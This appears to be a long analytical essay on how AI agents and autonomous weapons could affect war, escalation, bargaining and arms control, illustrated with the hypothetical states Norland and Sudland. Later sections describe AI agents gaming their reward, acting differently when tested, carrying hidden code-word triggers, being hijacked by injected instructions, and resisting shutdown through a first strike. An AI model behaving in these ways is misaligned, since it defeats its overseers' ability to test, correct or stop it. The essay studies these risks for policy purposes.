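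A conflict can escalate even if neither side intends it. Suppose two governments each try to calm things down by answering an attack with only 80% of the damage they suffered, but both overestimate that damage by 50%. Then *k*, the ratio of each retaliation to the attack before it, is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so each strike does 20% more damage than the last.

Those ten exchanges might take ten days or ten seconds. Over ten days, the foreign ministers have time to talk, and could agree after the fourth blow to make each further blow half the size of the one before. The blows would then add up to no more than about 7 times the first. Over ten seconds, the eleventh blow lands before anyone can make a phone call.

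The example exaggerates the danger somewhat. Missiles take minutes to fly and armies run out of them, so an exchange lasting seconds is plausible only in cyberspace or between swarms that are already close together. Delegation could also lower *k*. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that machines have no fear or instinct to save themselves, so they could hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. If the two governments could be sure that their agents would keep *k* at 0.8, a fast exchange would do no more damage than a slow one. Speed is dangerous because nobody can be sure of this in advance, and there would be no time to correct a mistake.

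### Losing the pause

During the Cold War, officers who received a false warning of nuclear attack had between ten minutes and several hours to check it. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes."

Altmann and Sauer explain that an exchange can halt all trading at once because it has authority over every trader, but nobody has that authority over states. Norland and Sudland can each build pauses only into their own forces. If Norland makes its agent wait thirty seconds before returning fire and Sudland does not, Norland may lose its launchers during the wait. Such pauses are therefore subject to the same dilemma as any other restraint. This is the strongest part of the case, because it depends on the lack of an authority above states and not on guesses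 about software.

Some pauses are much easier to accept than others, though. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, recommends keeping the computers that warn of a nuclear attack separate from those that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the message from one to the other. A country whose submarines would survive an attack gives up almost nothing by doing this. Klare and Liang also want every autonomous weapon to switch itself off when it loses radio contact with its controllers. Norland's generals would find that much harder to accept, because Sudland could then disable their drones by jamming them. Countries are therefore more likely to keep pauses for nuclear weapons than for drones, and the drone fighting in a war could speed up while the people in charge of the nuclear weapons still had time to think.

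Wars also end because people grow tired of the deaths, though this check works more slowly. Scharre suspects that wars will still end only when people have suffered enough, however many machines are fighting. If he is right, a war between machines could go on for some time before it caused enough suffering to end.

### The temptation to strike first

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make deliberate attacks more attractive, in addition to raising the risk of a war that nobody chose. A government that sends drones risks losing fewer soldiers, and therefore fewer votes. Small drones can be cheap enough to treat as expendable. A swarm can also attack from many directions at once, which makes it very hard to stop. None of these factors would change much alone, but together they give an advantage to the side that attacks first.

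In the worst case, swarms could attack nuclear missile launchers, or the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces rely on. Even if the attacker had little confidence of destroying them all, the possibility would make the other side nervous. Johnson emphasises that countries mix their nuclear and conventional forces, so a strike meant for one may hit or threaten the other. For example, if Norland sent drones to blind Sudland's air defences, Sudland might reasonably conclude that Norland was preparing to destroy its nuclear missiles.

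The Arms Control Association expects truck-mounted missile launchers to become vulnerable sooner than submarines, because reconnaissance swarms and better data processing could find the trucks while the sensors needed to find submarines are still immature. A country that depended on these launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could fire on warning, before an attack arrived, which would be dangerous even if nobody ever used a swarm to find its launchers.

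These effects are weaker in some conflicts. If only one side has autonomous weapons, the two-sided escalation that Altmann and Sauer fear doesn't arise. Unmanned weapons may also make it easier for leaders to back down, because a government can overlook the loss of a drone when it would have had to avenge a pilot. As Horowitz observed in NTI's *Risky Business*, a country that fights at machine speed may lose faster as well as win faster, which could deter a leader from starting a war or persuade one who expects war to attack first.

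### How scale changes attack and defence

Striking first also has a greater advantage when attack is easier than defence. Analysts often describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker needs three tanks for every one of the defender's, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because AI software is cheap to copy and so may greatly increase the number of drones a country can send or software flaws it can find.

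Their model of an invasion works like this. Suppose ten mountain passes connect Norland to Sudland, and each has room for one division. Sudland doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. Norland puts a full division into each pass that it attacks, and loses twice the strength of the defenders there. With equal armies, the results are:

| Divisions on each side | Defenders in each pass | Divisions that break through |
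|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps, and at first a larger attacking army can exploit more of them. But there are only ten passes, so once Sudland can hold them all properly, surprise no longer helps Norland. Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that growing investment will often help attackers at first and defenders later.

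The same reasoning applies to hacking. Suppose Sudland's software has 100 undiscovered flaws, and both countries search for them independently. Norland can use only the flaws that Sudland has missed. It can expect 9 usable flaws if each country finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100.

Defenders do not always catch up. Suppose each of Sudland's interceptors has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. If Norland fires 100 missiles and Sudland fires 100 interceptors, 20 missiles get through on average. If both sides fire 1,000, 200 get through. To do better, Sudland would have to fill the sky with so many interceptors that no missile could pass, and the interceptors would start getting in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger missile forces to keep favouring the attacker.

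Drone swarms fall between the passes and the missiles. A defending drone can hover near its target, coordinate with its neighbours and attack several intruders in turn, so a big enough defensive swarm might close every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this plausible but far from certain. They were more confident that swarms would help attackers while the swarms were still growing.

### Drones and hacking in 2025 and 2026

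The war in Ukraine has not yet tested the swarm argument. In December 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours that both sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but that people still controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. Ten thousand drones working together are very different from ten thousand each looking for a target, so Ukraine shows the effect of many cheap drones rather than of a swarm.

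Even this effect depends on what the attacker wants. When the attacker wants to take ground, drones have probably helped the defender, since they can spot and strike troops who gather for a breakthrough. They were one reason the front line had moved slowly for three years by then. In the mountain pass example, Norland can't surprise Sudland if Sudland can watch its division arrive.

Attack looks easier far behind the front. Scharre (2026) considers the conflict with Iran America's first experience of a new kind of war, in which cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups strike targets in the American rear. The technology is also spreading quickly. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. An army has far more depots, fuel tanks and parked aircraft than it can guard, so it is in the same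 position as Sudland with one division for ten passes, where extra spending on both sides helps the attacker. Russia seems to expect this to continue. According to a notice from CNAS, satellite images show it building a base that can launch large numbers of jet-powered drones.

The model shows which factors matter in hacking but not which side is ahead, because nobody knows how many flaws real software still contains. Defenders would benefit if both sides used similar AI tools, because they would tend to find the same flaws. In the example where each finds 50, complete overlap would leave Norland with no usable flaws instead of 25. But the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, while a hospital or power station may take months to install the repair. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, yet every AI agent gives an enemy something new to attack. Scharre, in *How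 the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, expects armed forces to adopt agents for tasks including offensive cyber operations over the next few years. CNAS lists attacks through corrupted training data, hidden backdoors and malicious instructions that hijack a language model. If Norland puts an agent in charge of its air defences, Sudland may find it easier to deceive the agent than to shoot down the interceptors.

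Whether a shift towards attack or defence is harmful can depend on where the balance starts. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a big advantage and worst when attack has a middling one, because they then need expensive forces to deter each other and any wars they do fight are large. When attack has a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about drones, rivals that keep building could pass through the middling range twice, first as attack gains and again as defence recovers.

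### Whether uncertainty makes leaders more careful

The obvious reply is that leaders who don't trust their machines will be reluctant to go to war using them. James Fearon made a general version of this argument in the 1990s, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention. He argued that if attack is easy, the result of a war is harder to predict, so leaders who dislike risk may choose not to attack. Suppose Norland has 50 towns. A war run by its officers has even odds of leaving it with 45 or 55, and a war run by untested agents has even odds of leaving it with none or 100. The average is 50 both times, but even a slightly cautious government will find the second war much more frightening. Horowitz also allows, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more careful. Sauer hasn't moved in this direction, and in *Stepping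 back from the brink* (2021) still held that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

Both sides are partly right, because the effect depends on whose machines the leaders distrust. Suppose Norland would lose 50 in a war it started. If it waits and Sudland strikes first, Norland loses 60 if most of its launchers would survive and 100 if few would. If neither side attacks, it loses nothing. Norland should then strike first only if it thinks the chance of a Sudland attack is above 83% when its launchers are safe, or above 50% when they are exposed.

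Now suppose Norland's ministers lose confidence in their own agents and raise the loss they expect from a war they start to 70. With safe launchers they should never strike first, and with exposed ones they should do so only if an attack is more than 70% likely. This uncertainty makes them more careful, as the reply predicts. But they may also worry that Sudland's agents will misread something and fire. If this raises their estimate of the chance of an attack from 40% to 75%, they should still wait if their launchers are safe, but strike if their launchers are exposed, despite their doubts about their own agents.

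So the answer depends largely on whether a country could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Leaders who are sure of this can be cautious about AI, but others may feel they have no time to be. Horowitz argued in NTI's *Risky Business* that the less confident leaders are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces. We could test this by checking whether countries that rely on a few exposed launchers automate their warning and launch systems before countries with well-hidden submarines do.

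## The view that AI agents could make and keep agreements that people cannot

Norland and Sudland would usually both do better to settle their quarrel than to fight, even when one side would gain by striking first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rivals so often fail to settle. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should almost always be a deal that gives each side what it could expect from fighting and spares both the damage. Anarchy and the security dilemma help to explain why states arm and distrust each other, but Fearon did not think they explained the failure to settle by themselves, because states that distrust each other can still bargain.

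The hopeful view of delegation is that if deals fail because leaders can hide their intentions and break their word, AI agents might succeed where people fail. Nobody can read a minister's mind or bind her successor. But a rival could in principle read an AI agent's program, and the program could keep running unchanged after the government that installed it had left office.

### Why rivals miss deals that both prefer

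Suppose Norland and Sudland both claim a gas field, whose value we set at 1. Norland would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Norland can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and Sudland can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Norland should prefer any share above 0.5 to war. Sudland should prefer any share above 0.3, which leaves Norland less than 0.7. So every split that gives Norland between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

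In general, if A would win with probability *p* and the war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither government likes risk for its own sake and that they can divide what is in dispute. Fearon thought that few disputes are truly indivisible, since one side can nearly always compensate the other with money or with concessions elsewhere. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

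The range can vanish if the two governments disagree about who would win. Suppose Norland thinks its chance is 0.75 and Sudland thinks the odds are even. Norland now wants at least 0.65, Sudland will concede at most 0.6, and no split satisfies both. They could solve this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. If Norland's air-defence agent is mediocre, Norland may still claim that it is superb to get better terms. Sudland knows this, so it discounts the claim even if it is true. Fearon's first obstacle is this private information, which each side has an incentive to misrepresent.

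Fearon's other main obstacle, the commitment problem, can prevent a deal even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose Norland will finish a new agent next year that raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Sudland can expect 0.3 from a war today but nothing from a war next year, when Norland could demand the whole field. Norland would be willing to promise Sudland 0.35 for good, because that would leave Norland better off than fighting now. But it will have no reason to keep the promise once the new agent is ready, so Sudland may attack now. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make a binding promise, and not from the shift in power alone. The security dilemma has the same cause, since states would not fear each other's weapons if they could bind themselves to use them only for defence.

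### How agents might remove the obstacles

Fearon gives three reasons why governments might disagree about their chances of winning a war. Patriotism may bias the leaders, analysts may draw different conclusions from the same complicated evidence, or one government may know something that the other doesn't. Good AI agents could help with bias and complexity by forecasting better than people do. Two accurate agents with the same evidence should produce similar estimates, but the estimates would differ if each agent overstated its own government's chances.

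Secrets are a harder problem, because Norland can't prove how good its interceptors are without helping Sudland defeat them. Unlike a human inspector, an AI agent can be made to forget the test results after seeing them. The two governments could build an agent together, load it onto an isolated computer and each give it their secret data. The agent would report only Norland's chance of winning, and the governments would then wipe the computer. This would work only if both governments trusted the computer and neither gave it false data, so it would reduce the incentive to lie about secrets without removing it.

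AI agents could address the commitment problem by making conditional commitments, in which one side's actions depend on what the other has bound itself to do. People often make such promises, but a minister who promises restraint in return for restraint can change her mind. A program can read the other side's program and respond to its contents.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they face only once. Each player writes a program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz took the idea from the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who saw that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

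Suppose Norland and Sudland must each decide whether to move missile launchers up to the border. The payoffs are the same as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma: each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does, and if only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Both countries submit the program "cooperate if your program is identical to mine, otherwise defect". The two programs match, so both sides keep their launchers back and get 3.

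If Norland submits any other program, the two programs will no longer match, so Sudland's program will move its launchers up and Norland will get at most 1. In the ordinary game, Norland was tempted by the chance of getting 4 while Sudland held back. That can't happen here, because Sudland's program responds to Norland's program in the same round. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium. Unlike in the repeated game, the two don't need to meet again.

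The method can support many other deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce by their own moves, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. With more than two players, the programs punish whichever player has submitted something different. Each side in the border game can always secure 1, so programs can sustain an unfair deal in which Sudland always keeps its launchers back while Norland tosses a coin, which gives Norland 3.5 and Sudland 1.5 on average. Both sides moving their launchers up is still an equilibrium, so programs don't guarantee that the two sides will reach a deal.

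The assumption of a shared computer fits international politics worst. Tennenholtz had in mind software agents on the internet, such as two users' programs deciding whether to share disk space. Norland and Sudland would need a machine that shows each program the other's true text, and they would need to know that the launchers will do what the programs decide. Trusting this machine would be an improvement over trusting each other only if the machine were easier to check.

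### Cooperation without identical programs

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If one of Norland's engineers adds a blank line to Norland's copy, the two copies no longer match and both sides move their launchers up. Rival armies are also unlikely to run identical software.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of comparing the programs' texts. One program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two such programs play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find the proof and cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because no valid proof could show that it will cooperate.

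*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler method. The program cooperates straight away with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but every step has a 5% chance of ending the chain with cooperation. The chain is about 20 steps long on average, and both programs end up cooperating. In the border game, an opponent that always defected against this program would get 1.15 on average, compared with 3 if it cooperated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extended the method to many more deals, but found that it can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

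Simulation is especially relevant to modern AI because it requires only running the other program, not understanding it. However, these results are about what suitably designed programs could do, and armies may not buy such programs.

Cobben and colleagues tested how 15 existing AI models respond to help of this kind. Without it, the models failed to choose the best action for the two sides taken together in 39% of the scenarios, and in just over half of the prisoner's dilemmas. Adding mechanisms such as communication and commitment devices improved the outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation helped most. But whoever writes a scenario can stipulate that a commitment will hold or that a mediator is honest, whereas Norland and Sudland would have to arrange these things themselves.

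### What an inspector can learn from an AI agent

A one-line program is easy to read, but the agents that armies want are likely to depend on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights. An inspector who reads the weights can't yet tell what the network will do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections, which rest on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. Inspectors have used neutron detectors, for example, to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are too immature to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

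Sudland could test Norland's agent without understanding it. If the agent never fired first in 10,000 simulated crises, Sudland could be about 95% confident that it would fire first in fewer than 3 in 10,000 crises of the same kind. But a real crisis might be of a different kind. Norland could also have trained the agent to attack on receiving a code word, which testers would be unlikely to guess. And Norland may not want to allow 10,000 tests, since Sudland would also learn from them how to deceive the agent.

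A better reply is to enforce the promise outside the neural network. Norland could install a short, ordinary program between the agent and the launchers that blocks any missile aimed across the border. Inspectors could read this program line by line, even if they couldn't understand the agent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses weapons with built-in limits like this, called active shields. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to make reliable than a rule against firing first. A geographical limit requires the weapon to determine only its own location, whereas a rule against firing first requires it to recognise an attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. Active shields would also need to make up a large part of the arsenal, because Norland could otherwise attack with its other weapons.

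Even after inspectors approve an agent, Norland may not use the copy they saw. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Secure chips in the launchers could help by reporting a cryptographic fingerprint of the program they were running. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But Sudland would have to trust the chips, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce flexible limits on AI systems could take several years to develop.

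Even with a reliable fingerprint, Sudland wouldn't know whether Norland had a second agent somewhere else. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret, highly capable systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. That would be intrusive, and it would be better at detecting the training of very powerful systems than at finding an air-defence agent that might run on a few machines. An inspected agent could also help its owner develop a successor without the same limits.

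### When breaking the promise pays too well

AI could make the commitment problem worse by increasing the reward for breaking a promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers a race to build AI far beyond human ability. It argues that both of Fearon's obstacles, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk that a rival will attack before the leader finishes.

Patell and Guest analyze a similar situation, in which the United States might gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to convince its rivals that it would not use this power to threaten their survival. In their model, a government makes a promise and loses *m* if it breaks it. Its rival then decides whether to attack or wait, and waiting lets the government gain an overwhelming advantage that it can exploit for a benefit of *V*. An aggressive government keeps its promise only if *m* is at least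 as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and the loss of reputation from breaking the promise is 20, the rival can't rely on the promise. Spending a lot of money beforehand to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A peaceful government might also become aggressive later, after an election or because power had changed its leaders' ambitions.

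Since reputation is unlikely to be enough, Patell and Guest consider giving someone else control of valuable property. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could still use its chips while it behaved well, but a country with overwhelming power might be able to take them back by force. Another idea is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike, but a rival would have an obvious reason to fake the signs of a strike. Patell and Guest call both ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

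### The same machines can make threats believable

A government that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then has to swerve or die. A threat to start a nuclear war, like a threat not to swerve, is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. An automatic launch system might make the nuclear threat believable, because a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account.

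Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested this idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament, and *Delegating Destruction* (2026) gives the full results. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They also read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's attack.

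The first group of citizens read a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other groups to make the contrast less stark. Each citizen saw one version of the threat, while each MP saw both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
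|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, at about 39% in both versions |
| **Support for defying the threat** | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Estimated chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 10.9% strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. But between 42% and 47% of that group, depending on the version, supported defying Putin, so automating the threat was far from certain to work.

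The MPs were less willing to defy the computer even though they didn't think it more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the machine was unfamiliar, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation would make automation useful to a blackmailer. But this was one small survey about an imaginary crisis, and it is weaker evidence of what leaders would do than of how the public sees automated threats.

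Everyone in the experiment also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and those given the automated version read that the system was switched on. In reality, Putin could announce such a system and leave it off, so threats have the same verification problem as promises. But threats may need much less proof. Suppose Sudland would lose 100 from a nuclear strike and 10 from giving in. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 10%. In the stag hunt from the first section, Norland needed to be two-thirds confident of Sudland's restraint before it held back. With numbers like these, poor verification hinders blackmailers less than it hinders governments that want to reassure each other.

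### What a state can check today

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to this, but Russia has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international consensus on the principle, citing a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. Rivals can read these laws and statements but can't tell from them what actually happens in a command bunker.

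A state's claim that it keeps a human in the loop is much easier to disprove than to prove. If Norland's interceptors respond to a surprise attack within half a second, Sudland can be confident that no officer approved the launch. If they respond after thirty seconds, an officer may have made the decision, or the software may have waited. An inspector could watch an officer press the button during an exercise, but Norland could bypass the button the next day. The inspector also couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or just approved whatever appeared on the screen.

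Some physical arrangements offer better evidence. If Norland kept its warning and launch computers separate, as Klare and Liang recommend, an inspector could check the cables. Norland could still connect the computers later or have a second channel elsewhere. Repeated visits would make Norland more likely to be caught doing so, but they would also reveal more about how its nuclear command works, which could help Sudland plan an attack on it. Sudland can check parts of Norland's claim, but it has no established way to confirm that a person will make the decision in a war.

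Incomplete evidence can still prevent a war, because a worried rival doesn't need to be certain that it is safe. Patell and Guest suggest steps the United States could begin without a technical breakthrough, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. They doubt any one step would be enough, but think several together might be if rivals are also unsure how powerful AI will become.

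Suppose Sudland would lose 100 if Norland used AI to crush it and 30 if it fought a preventive war now. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 30%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone the power to crush a rival, an 80% chance that Norland will get that power first, and an 80% chance that Norland would then use it. The product is 32%, so Sudland attacks. If new laws and inspections lower the last figure to 60%, the product falls to 24% and Sudland waits. But if Sudland were already sure that Norland was about to gain this power, the same laws and inspections would leave the risk at 60%, and Sudland would still attack.

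## The view that the agents' own goals become the main danger

Norland and Sudland both struggle to find out what Norland's air-defence agent would do in a crisis. Norland's engineers trained the agent, but they can't read its goals in its weights any better than a foreign inspector can. On the fourth view, delegation therefore adds a second dilemma to the one between the two states. Each government fears its rival's agents but also has to trust its own, and stopping to check them puts it at a disadvantage against its rival.

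Suppose Norland's engineers see a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that would do 50 units of damage to the country. They could find and repair the fault by taking the agent out of service for a month, which would prevent an expected 5 units of damage. If the month offline makes a Sudland attack 2 percentage points more likely, and an attack would do 100 units of damage, the check adds an expected 2 units and Norland should go ahead. If relations get worse and the month offline makes an attack 8 points more likely, the check adds an expected 8 units and Norland should leave the agent running, even though it may be faulty.

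### Agents with the wrong goals

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways an agent could end up with goals its makers didn't intend. The makers may specify the wrong objective. If Norland rewards its agent for the share of incoming drones it shoots down, the agent could improve its score by provoking raids that are easy to stop. Or training may reward the right behaviour without revealing the reason for it. An agent that holds fire because engineers are watching scores as well as one that does so because it accepts its orders. The most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

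Rendall and colleagues think that the makers of an AI far more intelligent than people could face a security dilemma with it. People would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect them to shut it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Promises wouldn't help much, because the makers would want to keep an off switch in case they had misjudged the AI, and that switch would threaten the AI. This argument assumes that the AI has some reason to keep running, which the earlier arguments about instrumental goals and natural selection make plausible but don't prove.

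Nobody knows how likely such an AI is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. So the worry is common among researchers, but they were guessing about systems that nobody had built.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

A team can know that its AI is dangerous and still take too few precautions, because a more careful team might lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses its level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes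 a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

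Suppose Norland and Sudland are the only teams, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both should take full precautions. Each then has a 50% chance of building a working AI. If Norland cut its precautions from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 55%. But a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so its chance of building a working AI would fall to just over 49%.

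Now suppose each side learns its own capability, and Norland's is 1.4. In equilibrium, each side sets its precautions at half its capability, so Norland chooses 0.7. It wins 70% of the time and its AI works in 70% of those cases, so its chance of success is 49%. With full precautions, the chance would be only 40%. A less capable team takes fewer precautions because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. Averaged over all the capabilities the two sides might have, the risk of disaster is one in three.

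Finally, suppose both sides know that Norland's capability is 1.4 and Sudland's is 1.0. Sudland would get nothing if Norland succeeded, so it will give up any precaution that keeps it from winning. Norland is sure to stay ahead only if its precautions are no greater than its lead of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If Sudland's capability were 0.3, Norland could be completely safe and still stay ahead. But three times out of four the lead is less than 1, and the average risk is about 42%.

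The same formulas show what happens with less enmity or more teams:

| Average risk of disaster when *µ* is 2 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals sometimes lowers the risk. If *e* is 0.2 and *µ* is 0.5, the risk is 72% when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 35% when both know everything. A team that barely minds losing will accept second place once it sees that it is behind.

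These results complicate the case for inspections. If Norland and Sudland showed each other how capable their AI was without agreeing on precautions, they might both become more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they would have to cover how careful each side is, which is harder to observe than how capable it is.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the race has one finish line and that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Norland and Sudland could keep improving their air-defence agents for decades without either winning, so the model fits a race to build one overwhelmingly powerful AI much better than it fits ordinary military purchases. It may also understate how much rivals hate losing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*,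 recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Racing also makes safety tests less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that learning a system is unsafe is of little use if the race keeps developers from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

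### Losing control while every agent obeys

People could lose control even if no agent ever disobeyed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and companies need them as workers and customers. In the United States, labour income equals around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. A government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

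Rivalry gives governments a reason to stop depending on their citizens. Suppose Norland has 100,000 conscripts, and its parliament pays for good schools and clinics partly because it needs healthy, loyal recruits. Sudland replaces most of its soldiers with agents and becomes stronger, so Norland does the same. Companies replace their staff for similar reasons, and after twenty years most of Norland's tax revenue comes from AI profits. Norlanders can still vote, but their government loses little by ignoring what they want between elections, and machines now do the policing. Nobody planned this outcome, and each agent did what its owner asked.

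Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state to one that lives on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of its elites and army and needs less from its citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, Norwegians still staff their army, courts and tax offices, and an AI-run state might not need people even for that.

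Voters might try to protect themselves while they still have power, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be easy, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that profit influencing politicians and public opinion. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily would also worry about falling behind one that didn't. In the milder outcome they describe, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford basic necessities. It is much easier to see how people would lose bargaining power than why they would lose everything, but even the milder outcome would be bad.

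### Why winning might not make a state safer

Governments race because they want to be safe from each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat this purpose. They start by accepting the racers' main assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.

An AI project that promised an advance sudden enough to overwhelm every army would give rivals a strong reason to attack before it was finished. If they could steal its secrets instead, its lead would disappear. Such a sudden advance would also leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Even if the AI were fully under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower the rest of their own government, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end it in America.

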